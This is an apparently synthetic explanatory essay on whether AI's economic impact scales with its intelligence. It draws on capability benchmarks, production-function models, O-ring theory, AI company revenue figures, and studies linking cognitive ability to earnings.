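# Does the economic impact of AI scale with its intelligence?

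## What it would mean for impact to scale with intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become much better at cognitive work in the past few years. Here, the intelligence of an AI system means how well it performs cognitive tasks, and its economic impact means the change in output or welfare that it causes, for a single task, a firm or a whole economy. If impact keeps pace with intelligence, forecasters can predict economic growth largely from gains in AI ability. Otherwise, they can accept that the models have become much better and still expect a decade of fairly ordinary growth.

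According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones expects AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, holds by contrast that value grows faster than intelligence. The economist Noah Smith noted on the blog Noahpinion in 2026 that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open for 87 years, while American productivity growth was decent but unremarkable and long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade earlier. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* points out that governments are writing budgets and setting pension obligations now, before the question is settled, and that each such decision relies on one forecast or another.

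### Shapes of return

Suppose intelligence had an agreed unit, so that we could plot economic value against it. Returns are linear if each equal step in intelligence adds the same amount of value. They are diminishing if each step adds less than the one before, and saturating if value approaches a finite limit as intelligence rises.

Economists usually prefer to measure returns in percentages, using elasticity, which is the percentage change in output for a one percent change in an input. An elasticity of 1 means output grows in proportion to the input, so doubling the input doubles output. Above 1, output grows more than proportionally. Linear returns aren't always proportional. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year without AI, and $100,000 more for each step up in its AI system's intelligence. Its returns are linear, but doubling the system's intelligence would less than double its revenue.

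"Diminishing returns" can also describe very different futures, because the inputs to AI have been growing exponentially. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, cites an estimate that training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. If the elasticity of value with respect to compute were only 0.1, a case of steeply diminishing returns, value would still rise by about 15% a year for as long as the fourfold growth lasted. The long-run American trend for output per person is roughly 2%. If value instead followed the logarithm of compute, it would rise by the same amount each year, and its growth rate would fall toward zero. If value saturated, growth from this source would end.

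### The problem of units

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so researchers use proxies, usually scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), training compute, or the length of the tasks a model can complete. Because these rise at different rates, the shape of the curve relating economic impact to intelligence depends on which proxy they pick.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability score for each model. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The score grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. The paper's average estimate, from three families of Llama models, works out at about 0.39 points per tenfold increase. For a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train, gaining the first 0.39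 points takes another 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and gaining the next 0.39 takes ten times as many. Plotted against compute itself rather than its logarithm, the score therefore follows a curve that gets flatter and flatter.

The same score can also be converted into a measure that grows much faster. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model. METR (2026) defines this as the amount of serial human labor the model can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the model can work on its own. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon rises exponentially with their capability score, with a fairly good fit (R² of 0.85). By their formula, a gain of 0.39 points multiplies the horizon by about four.

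The same improvement can therefore be described as a tenfold rise in compute, a modest fixed step on the index, or a fourfold rise in task length. If a model's economic value were exactly proportional to its time horizon, value would grow more than proportionally with the index and less than proportionally with compute, with an elasticity to compute of about 0.6. That figure is quite uncertain, because the three Llama families gave quite different slopes. People who argue for accelerating returns and people who argue for diminishing returns could both be right about the same models, if the first group measures intelligence by the index and the second by compute.

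Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that none of these scales is the true one. Degrees Celsius are useful because one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat, and no measure of AI ability has that property. If the time horizon did, the single version step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) would be a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. That is hard to believe, even allowing for noise in the measurements. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over twenty.

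Capability indexes are no better for measuring how far apart two models are in intelligence, because the spacing of their points depends largely on the curve that the designers assume between ability and test scores. The research group Epoch AI calls a value on its index, taken alone, "an abstract number". Its *Methodology* explains that the scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model must gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on the benchmark ARC-AGI, but about 35 to do the same on WeirdML.

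Raw benchmark scores have a cruder version of this issue. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that gains 20 percentage points may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems.

The choice of measure matters economically because customers want different things from the same improvement. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) imagines two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job. If the agent gets 99% of individual steps right and errors are independent, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing a 693-step job. For the first engineer,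 the improvement raises the success rate on each step by less than one percentage point, and little further gain is possible. For the second, it makes the job the agent can finish with even odds ten times longer, and reaching 99.99% would make it about ten times longer again.

Chess engines can keep improving, perhaps for a very long time, but their value is bounded for a buyer who only wants to beat humans. Any budget smartphone can already beat a world champion, as Fogelson and colleagues observe, so this buyer has no reason to pay for a better engine.

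The main remedy for the problem of units is to name the proxy every time and avoid applying a slope measured against one proxy to another. Lewis reluctantly settles on money as the least bad yardstick, because what people will pay for an upgraded model shows how much the upgrade is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. That is nearly enough for the present question. One can ask how value changes with training compute, or with a given benchmark score, and get a meaningful answer, as long as nobody reports it as the return to intelligence in general.

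### Complements and the ceiling on output

Even with a perfect unit of measurement, we wouldn't know the shape of the curve relating impact to intelligence, because intelligence rarely produces anything alone. Two inputs are complements when more of one is worth little without more of the other. Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* gives manufacturing as an example. Smarter controllers can run a production line well, but a plant still needs robots and assembly equipment, and manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average to complete. The plant is the scarce input, or bottleneck.

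Economists have a standard formula for this, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply it to AI. One of them is an AI expert and the other an economist, and they hoped to turn a disagreement about outcomes into a disagreement about parameters. They split production into a physical part, P, and an intelligence part, I:

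Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output and τ is the weight on the physical part. The parameter ρ determines how easily one part can replace the other, and is usually restated as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The two parts are perfect substitutes when σ is infinite and complements when σ is below 1, in which case output saturates if only one part grows.

A small example shows how much depends on σ. Suppose the two parts have equal weights and the physical input and intelligence both start at 1, so that output is 1 for any value of σ. Intelligence then rises to 10 while the physical input stays at 1.

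- With perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) the formula is an ordinary average of 1 and 10, and output rises to 5.5.
- With σ = 1 it becomes the geometric mean, the square root of 1 × 10, and output rises to 3.16.
- With σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) it is the harmonic mean, 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/10), and output rises to 1.82.

| Intelligence | Output, perfect substitutes | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
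| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.050 | 1.049 | 1.048 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Without limit | No limit | No limit | 2 |

Output is linear in intelligence only in the column for perfect substitutes, where each extra unit of intelligence always adds half a unit of output. Even there, ten times the intelligence yields 5.5 times the output, because half of the starting output came from the physical input, which is held fixed. That column also makes the strong assumption that enough intelligence could make up for having no physical input at all.

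In the row for 1.1, a 10% gain in intelligence raises output by about 5% in all three worlds. The elasticity starts at 0.5 in each world and diverges only as intelligence grows, reaching 0.91, 0.5 and 0.09 when intelligence is 10. Researchers therefore cannot tell which world the economy is in from a study of a modest improvement, however careful. Early productivity gains from AI are compatible both with output being close to a ceiling and with there being no ceiling.

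The height of the ceiling is also very sensitive to σ. In this example it is 2 times today's output when σ is 0.5, about 5 times when σ is 0.7, and 512 times when σ is 0.9, which is too high to be a limit in practice. Kording and Marinescu take their value of σ from studies of how capital replaces labor in manufacturing. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026), a model of labor markets in developing economies, cites estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 for capital and labor in the United States, but cautions that these concern traditional capital and not AI. For AI and formal workers it explores values from 0.8 to 1.6, a range that includes both saturation and growth without limit. The analogy between AI and older machines is reasonable, but the case for saturation depends heavily on it, because neither paper measures how far machine intelligence can replace physical inputs.

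The ceiling on output can also rise. With σ at 0.5 and intelligence very abundant, output is close to twice the physical input, so the economy grows about as fast as its physical side. Kording and Marinescu note that capital input in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. A technologist would reply that AI might speed up the building of robots and factories, or might turn physical tasks into virtual ones. Kording and Marinescu allow for the second possibility, which they model as a rise in σ over time. They think the two professions disagree mainly because economists who expect mild effects treat the physical and intelligence sectors as complements, while AI experts who expect a transformation treat them as substitutes.

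### Better, broader, or more copies

The I in the formula is also ambiguous. An AI system can do the same tasks better or do more kinds of tasks, or its owners can run more or faster copies of it. People tend to attribute all of these to "intelligence". Kording and Marinescu partly do so too, because they define AI capital as effective compute, which is hardware multiplied by its utilization rate and by the efficiency of the algorithms. Effective compute goes up when a model gets smarter, but also when someone opens another data center to run the old model.

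A simple model that Windows on Theory takes from the economist Benjamin Jones shows the difference between machines getting better at their tasks and machines taking on more tasks. Machines do some fraction of the tasks, the automation share, and are λ times as productive at them as people. People do the rest. If every task is necessary, overall productivity is the harmonic mean of the two speeds. With half the tasks automated and λ at 10, productivity is 1.82 times its old level, the same result as in the CES example. Making the machines another ten times better at the same tasks raises this only to 1.98. If instead the machines get no better at their current tasks but take over half of the remaining ones, productivity rises to 3.08 times its old level, and the limit it approaches as λ grows doubles from 2 to 4.

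So a smarter model may be worth a great deal, but mainly for the new tasks it can take on. This also helps explain why returns to intelligence might look uneven. A gain that makes a model capable of a new kind of work is worth more than an equal gain that doesn't.

Running more copies of an AI can raise output even if the model doesn't improve. Smith notes on Noahpinion that the supply of human minds depends on birth rates, whereas firms can build data centers whenever they choose to reinvest some of their output, and that the resulting gain has very little to do with whether AI is smarter than people. Windows on Theory roughly estimates that, if capital stays fixed and output grows with the workforce at an elasticity of 0.6, adding 10 million AI workers to an American labor force of 160 million raises output by about 4%, and doubling the workforce raises it by about 50%. Returns also diminish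 here, since the new workers must share the old capital. Someone who plotted output against benchmark scores while the copies were being added would wrongly attribute this gain to intelligence.

In practice, the margins overlap. A model that works longer on a problem often gives a better answer, so extra computing can increase quality as well as quantity. The size of the improvement depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that on HealthBench, a test of medical questions, all six models stopped gaining much within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens (the short fragments of text that models read and write). On other tests, some models were still improving at the largest budgets tested.

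### Who believes in linear returns?

Hardly anyone explicitly claims that economic impact rises linearly with AI intelligence. Mostly, readers see a capability chart climb steadily and assume the economy will grow with it. The people who make the charts do not encourage this. Ho and colleagues caution that benchmarks cover only a fraction of economically useful work, and METR published its note on time horizons because others were drawing conclusions that its evidence did not fully support. Altman claims that impact rises faster than linearly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers to speak of "marginal returns to intelligence", which leaves the shape of the curve open and draws attention to whatever else a task requires.

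## The claim that value grows faster than intelligence

Altman set out the claim that value grows faster than intelligence in *Three Observations* (2025), an essay on his blog. The first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly computing power and data. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. The third is that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". Altman concludes that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment in AI to stop in the near future.

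Ho and colleagues' capability score, which tracks the logarithm of training compute, is decent evidence for the first observation. The second is roughly right but somewhat optimistic. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the fall in quality-adjusted prices at 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. But customers who always want the best models pay more each year. Gundlach and colleagues also found that running these models gets 3 to 18 times more expensive annually, because they are bigger and reason for longer.

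Altman gives no data for the third observation, and it carries most of the weight.

### From resources to value

If intelligence I grows with the logarithm of resources R, we can choose units so that I = ln R. If value V is linear in intelligence, then V = a + bI = a + b ln R, and each additional unit of value requires multiplying resources by the same factor. For example, if a tenfold increase in resources brings an extra $1 billion a year, the next $1 billion takes a hundred times the original resources, and the one after that takes a thousand times. The elasticity of value with respect to resources is b/V, which shrinks as value grows.

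If value is exponential in intelligence, then V = e^(kI) = R^k. The elasticity is now a constant, k. If k is 0.5, quadrupling resources only doubles value, so returns to resources still diminish.

If value grows super-exponentially with intelligence, each step in intelligence raises value by a larger percentage than the last, so the elasticity of value with respect to resources keeps rising. Many formulas have this property. In the one in the table, the elasticity starts at zero and rises by 0.5 with every tenfold increase in resources.

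| Resources | Value, linear in intelligence | Value, exponential (k = 0.5) | Value, super-exponential | Elasticity in the super-exponential case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 32 | 178 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 100 | 10,000 | 2 |

Someone who had seen only the first tenfold increase would rank the super-exponential world last of the three.

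Suppose an investor receives all of this value and pays c for each unit of resources. In the linear case, the investor should buy resources until R = b/c, which means spending b in total, regardless of c. With cheaper chips or better algorithms, the investor gets more intelligence for the same money but has no reason to spend more. If value were linear in intelligence, exponentially growing investment would be a mistake even if Altman's first two observations were true, so the case for that investment depends on his third.

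A weaker version of the third observation would be enough, though. If V = R^0.5, the best budget is 1/(4c), so a tenfold fall in the cost of resources justifies a tenfold larger budget. Exponentially falling costs can therefore support exponentially growing investment even if the elasticity is constant and well below 1. If value is super-exponential, the elasticity eventually passes 1, after which bigger investments earn a better return than smaller ones even if costs stop falling. In the table this happens at 100 times the starting resources. By then, value per unit of resources has dropped to a tenth of its original level, so the investor has to be willing to wait for returns to improve.

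### Tasks that pay only above a threshold

The usual argument for rising returns is that many tasks are worth giving to AI only once it is reliable enough. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm in which a worker prompts an AI system, checks the result, and tries again until it is right. Suppose a step takes 8 minutes by hand, and each AI attempt takes 4 minutes to prompt and check. The AI saves time only if more than half of its attempts succeed, so an improvement from 20% to 40% is worth nothing to this firm.

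Their worked example adds a second step, which takes 6 minutes by hand and is much harder for the AI. As the AI's success rate on the easy step rises from 50% to 90%, the firm gives it only that step, and the expected time for the job falls from 14 minutes, the time for both steps by hand, to 10.4. At about 92%, it becomes worthwhile to let the AI do both steps in a row, with a single check at the end. A perfect AI reduces the time to 4 minutes, so the last ten percentage points save 6.4 minutes, compared with 3.6 for the previous forty. Returns diminish between the thresholds at which the AI takes on another step, and jump at each threshold. The gains are also limited, because the worker still spends 4 minutes on prompting and checking however good the AI gets.

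Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, makes a related argument about the whole economy, that most of the future gains will come from tasks AI cannot yet do at all. Erdil mainly disputes the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu assumes that language models can affect about 20% of tasks, that automation is worthwhile for 23% of those, and that costs on them fall by about 15%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but expects AI to become capable of more tasks. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics or image generation. AI programming has since become a large business. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* attributes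 much of Anthropic's growth to demand from companies for Claude's coding ability.

Erdil's examples are good evidence that value grows in jumps and that extrapolating from today's tasks will miss some of those jumps, but they are weaker evidence that total value accelerates. Acceleration requires later steps in intelligence to make more new work possible than earlier steps of the same size. If each step added the same amount of work, total value would rise roughly in a straight line, even if each task had a sharp threshold.

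In a calculation in Barak's post on Windows on Theory, value seems to grow faster than intelligence. The calculation assumes that the fraction of tasks that take a person longer than some time T shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so each doubling of AI's time horizon halves the fraction of tasks it can't do. If the horizon doubles every six months, AI goes from being able to do half the tasks in an industry to 97% of them in two years. Barak calls the assumption very rough and "extremely aggressive", because firms take time to adopt what AI can do and the share of tasks that machines perform has historically grown slowly and steadily.

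The calculation also counts tasks rather than hours, which makes a big difference. Under the same 1/T rule, long tasks are rare, but each takes so long that tasks of one to two months take up as many hours in total as tasks of one to two minutes. Each doubling of the horizon therefore adds the same share of working time. If tasks range from one minute to a full working year, covering them all takes about 17 doublings, each adding about 6 percentage points. An AI with a horizon of 32 minutes could do 97% of the tasks, but those tasks make up only about 30% of the working time.

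This slower version fits Altman's third observation better. In Benjamin Jones's model, if AI does its share of the work at negligible cost, output per worker is 1 divided by the share still left to people. After the first eight doublings, output is 1.9 times its original level, and after sixteen it is 19 times. Because the time horizon grows exponentially with Ho and colleagues' capability score, value grows super-exponentially as intelligence rises linearly. This is probably the best available model for Altman's claim, but it works only if the share left to people falls nearly to zero. If people must keep doing 10% of the work, because it is physical or the law requires a person, output can never exceed ten times its original level.

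### Long chains of steps

Another argument for rising returns comes from development economics. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, wanted to explain why small differences in skill could go with enormous differences in income between countries. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In Kremer's model a product requires n tasks, and a mistake in any of them can ruin it. Expected output is

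E(y) = k^α (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) nB

where k is capital, α measures how strongly output depends on capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Each q is a worker's skill, defined as the fraction of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average.

With 20 tasks, 36% of the value survives if q is 0.95 throughout, and 82% survives if q is 0.99, so a gain of about 4% in reliability more than doubles output. Capital amplifies the effect, because firms give more of it to workers who make fewer mistakes and so waste less. If firms can rent capital at a fixed price and α is one third, the same gain multiplies output by about 3.4. Kremer also assumes that a firm can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. If that holds for AI, running more copies of a weak model can't replace using a better one.

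For a chain of fixed length, though, the gains soon level off. Increasing the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing 20 steps from 82% to 98%, which leaves at most 2 points to gain. Returns stay high only if people use the extra reliability to attempt longer chains. Kremer expected them to, and showed that more skilled workers will choose technologies with more tasks.

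Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply this reasoning to language models. Their formula generalizes the arithmetic in Fogelson and colleagues' example of the two engineers. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it has an even chance of finishing about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. They tested real models by giving them a list of words, each with a number, and asking them to look up one word after another and keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones completed many more steps correctly. The formula assumes that p is constant, but models made more mistakes once their context contained their own earlier mistakes, although models that reasoned before answering did not. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, against 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best.

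Sinha and colleagues say that continued investment might be worth the cost if the length of tasks indicates their economic value. Even if it does, their argument does not fully support Altman's claim. If the error rate falls by a fixed percentage for each 1% increase in resources, the length of the job a model can complete grows as a constant power of resources. Value then follows V = R^k, the exponential case, in which the elasticity is constant.

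The O-ring argument also depends on mistakes being hard to catch. Suppose a worker can spot each mistake immediately and have the AI redo the step. At 95% reliability, 20 steps take about 21.1 attempts on average, and at 99% they take 20.2. The improvement that more than doubled output now saves about 4% of the attempts. Greater reliability should therefore matter much more in work like launching a shuttle than in work where a quick automatic test finds the errors.

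The multiplication that makes O-ring returns so steep also produces bottlenecks. Suppose AI does 10 of the 20 steps, and people do the other 10 with 95% reliability. Raising the AI's reliability from 95% to 99% lifts the chance of success from 36% to 54%, and a perfect AI lifts it only to 60%. In Kremer's model, the gain from improving any one worker is proportional to the skill of all the others, so better AI raises the value of better human work. Improving the people from 95% to 99% adds 18 percentage points to the success rate when the AI is at 95%, and 31 points when the AI is perfect.

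*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that workers who hand over some tasks can spend more time on the rest and do them better, which raises the ceiling somewhat. In its model, firms may need to automate several tasks at once even when AI improves smoothly, and workers' income can rise because the tasks they keep become more valuable. The O-ring structure therefore supports Altman's third observation when AI improves every step, but works against it when people keep some of the steps.

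### The revenue of AI companies

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's filing that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while operating expenses rose by about 65%, partly because short-term computing contracts were expensive. The twelvefold annual increase seems consistent with value growing faster than intelligence, but two quarters from one company can't show whether the elasticity of value with respect to intelligence is rising or falling.

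OpenAI has published a slightly longer series, which allows a rough test. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by the company's chief financial officer, gives OpenAI's computing capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, and its annualized revenue as $2 billion, $6 billion and over $20 billion. Revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt in each year, so the elasticity of revenue with respect to computing capacity was about 1 throughout. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, revenue grew exponentially with intelligence. This is much faster than linear growth, but the figures show no sign of the rising elasticity that Altman's third observation implies.

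Even this reading is generous, because the capacity is used to serve customers as well as to train new models. A company whose customers double needs roughly twice as many chips, even if its model hasn't improved. Revenue also pays for the next round of chips, so revenue growth leads to more capacity as well as the reverse. Friar believes that more computing power would have brought in customers faster, which suggests that OpenAI was selling access to as many copies of its models as it could run.

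Revenue combines the effects of ability, price and adoption, which can move in opposite directions. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, according to its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), so customers would have to use five times as much of it to keep revenue level. Anthropic's filing attributes a loss of about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters to price reductions and discounts, which did not make those customers worse off.

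In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, to estimate how use responds to price. They found a short-run elasticity just above 1, meaning that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. Some of that increase is probably customers switching between providers of the same model. So cheaper AI does lead to more use, as Altman observed, but revenue barely changes, at least in the short run.

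The same data are mixed on how much buyers will pay for ability. The price of matching the best models of 2023 fell about a thousandfold, yet the average price paid per token stayed fairly constant because buyers kept moving to better models. But while programmers mostly used models near the frontier, people who wanted translation or role-play were content with much weaker ones. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues conclude that for many uses the extra intelligence of frontier models does not seem to justify the higher price. One would expect this pattern if value rises steeply with intelligence in some kinds of work and has already levelled off in others.

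Adoption explains another part of Anthropic's growth. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the American central bank, reports that firms expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. That increase of about 50% is far smaller than Anthropic's twelvefold growth. Some of Anthropic's gain presumably came from its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the company overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April. Sales that move from one AI company to another raise the winner's revenue but don't necessarily add to the economy.

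Revenue can also understate the impact of AI. If a firm pays $1 million for AI and saves $3 million in costs, the AI company's revenue doesn't include the firm's $2 million gain. If competition then cuts the price to $100,000, the AI company's revenue from that firm falls by 90% while the savings stay the same. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets current pricing as a sign that AI companies are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit. If so, customers may be keeping much of the value.

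But customers also pay for AI that does little for them. Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* that Friar herself sees a "mismatch" between what AI can do and the value companies get from it. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. If the story is accurate, the full bill counted toward Anthropic's revenue, regardless of what the client got for it.

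## Cognitive ability and earnings among people

People also differ in how well they do cognitive work, and researchers have long compared their test scores with their pay. If pay stops rising with ability above some level, the economic impact of AI might also stop rising with its intelligence at some point.

The human data also have a problem with units. IQ scores are based on how people rank against each other. A score of 115 is one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the average, and higher than about 84% of people get. An IQ of 150 therefore doesn't mean 50% more intelligence than an IQ of 100. Researchers can measure how much pay rises with each standard deviation of ability, but not whether it rises in proportion to ability.

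### The Swedish plateau

The best-known evidence for a ceiling comes from Sweden. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the conscription test scores of 59,000 men with their later wages. The men took the test at 18 or 19, according to Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), and the wages cover 11 years around age 40. The draft board combines the test's four parts (reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical comprehension) into a score from 1 to 9.

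Cognitive ability and wages rise together over most of the wage range, but above about €60,000 a year average ability levels off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners score slightly worse than the men who earn just less than them. Kording and Marinescu cite this as evidence that returns to intelligence saturate.

That doesn't follow. Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able men are at each wage, whereas the return to intelligence depends on how much men earn at each level of ability. The answers can look very different. Here is an invented population of 1,000 men:

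| Ability | Men | Earning €40,000 | Earning €80,000 | Earning €160,000 | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 740 | 40 | 20 | €45,000 |
| High | 180 | 90 | 60 | 30 | €73,000 |
| Very high | 20 | 2 | 12 | 6 | €100,000 |

Men who earn €160,000 have the same mix of abilities as men who earn €80,000. The average wage still rises almost linearly with ability, by about €27,000 or €28,000 per step, because ability helps men get well-paid work. Luck then determines which of them earn €160,000 rather than €80,000.

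Luck can even make average ability dip among the highest earners. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a simulation by Denrell and Liu in which people who succeed early become more likely to succeed again. Extremely skilled people still do very well, but they are rare, and moderately skilled people who had a lucky start outnumber them among the most successful. Luck could also matter a lot for earnings in Sweden, where ability explains little of the variation. *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) uses the same enlistment test for more than a million men, and its model, which includes only ability and year of birth, explains just 5% of the variation in the logarithm of labor earnings.

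The test is also coarse. On a standard nine-point scale, roughly the top 4% all get a 9, so a man who is one in 25 scores the same as a man who is one in 10,000. The Swedish data therefore can't show whether men at the one-in-10,000 level are more common among the highest earners.

The coarseness of the test scores probably doesn't explain the plateau, though, because Finland has a similar test and no plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the Swedish analysis with Finnish conscripts and found almost the same curve for the bottom 90% of earners, but a steeper one above that. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings score on average at about the 60th percentile of ability, men at the 90th percentile at about the 68th, and the top 1% at the 80th. Terviö got this shape with both the nine-point scale and much finer scores. The curve steepens even though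 the Finnish wage records replace each year's top 1% of wages with a single figure, which would tend to flatten it at the top.

Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö later found the same in Norway, with data on more than 350,000 men in each country. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the relationship between ability and earnings is steepest at the top, whether one looks at ability for a given level of earnings or earnings for a given level of ability.

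Terviö calls the difference between Sweden and the other two countries a mystery. One possibility is that Swedish top earners take more of their income as dividends or capital gains, which a study of wages leaves out. Bastani and colleagues found that one standard deviation more ability goes with about 20% more labor earnings but 60% more capital income. However, Terviö's Finnish study also left out capital income, and leaving out entrepreneurs' income as well made little difference to its results. Another possibility is that some future top earners in Sweden didn't try hard on the test. Two countries against one isn't decisive evidence, but the Swedish plateau is a weak basis for claiming that earnings generally level off at high ability.

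### Earnings at each level of ability

Studies that start from ability mostly find a fairly linear relationship. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) found no threshold above which higher scores stopped being useful, contrary to the common belief that extra ability stops helping, or even starts to hurt, above an IQ of 100 or 120. It used four representative studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain from youth. For most outcomes in work, education, health and social life, the relationship with ability was either a moderate to strong linear trend or practically nil. Allowing for a curve explained on average only another 0.1% of the variation. But a representative sample of that size contains only about 500 people from the top 1%, so the result is weak evidence about the extremes.

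In Finland, average earnings rank rises almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, and a little faster above that. For Sweden, the review *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* describes an analysis by Lindqvist and colleagues in which earnings rise fastest with ability among the lowest scorers and at similar rates across the rest of the range.

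Researchers need a harder test to study the most able people, because a test on which they all get nearly full marks can't rank them, just as a benchmark that every model passes can't rank AI systems. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, therefore gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American college entrance exam for students several years older. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) note in *Intellectual Precocity* that more than a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1%.

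Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,975 of these children for 20 years and found that differences in ability within the top 1% still seemed to matter. In the top quarter of this group, 13.2% later held patents and 10.5% reached the top 5% of incomes. In the bottom quarter, both figures were 4.8%. The top quarter were therefore more than twice as likely to reach that income level, though nearly nine in ten of them did not.

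The psychologist Lewis Terman began a similar study of gifted children a century ago, and Kording and Marinescu cite it as evidence that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful. IQ has no natural zero, so it is hard to say what proportionate success would be. *Systematic Literature Review*, a survey of research on gifted adults, found that they, including Terman's subjects, earned more than comparison groups. But Terman's data are weak evidence either way. According to the John Templeton Foundation, he included few poor and almost no non-white children, and he wrote letters of recommendation for many of the subjects whose careers he was tracking.

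### National test scores and national income

A country's average test score predicts its income far more strongly than a person's score predicts that person's wage, which is the central puzzle of Garett Jones's *Hive Mind*, a book on intelligence and national prosperity. In the Swedish figures, a standard deviation (15 IQ points) goes with 20% higher earnings. At that rate, a country whose average is 30 points higher than another's would be about 44% richer, but the richest countries have well over ten times the income per head of the poorest.

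Jones's explanation is that much of the benefit of ability goes to other people. People with higher scores tend to save more and cooperate more readily, which helps their neighbors, and they may vote for better economic policies. They also make fewer mistakes in the kind of work that Kremer's O-ring model describes, where one error can waste everyone's effort. A worker's wage reflects few of these effects, but national income includes all of them. If Jones is right, studies of wages greatly understate the return to intelligence.

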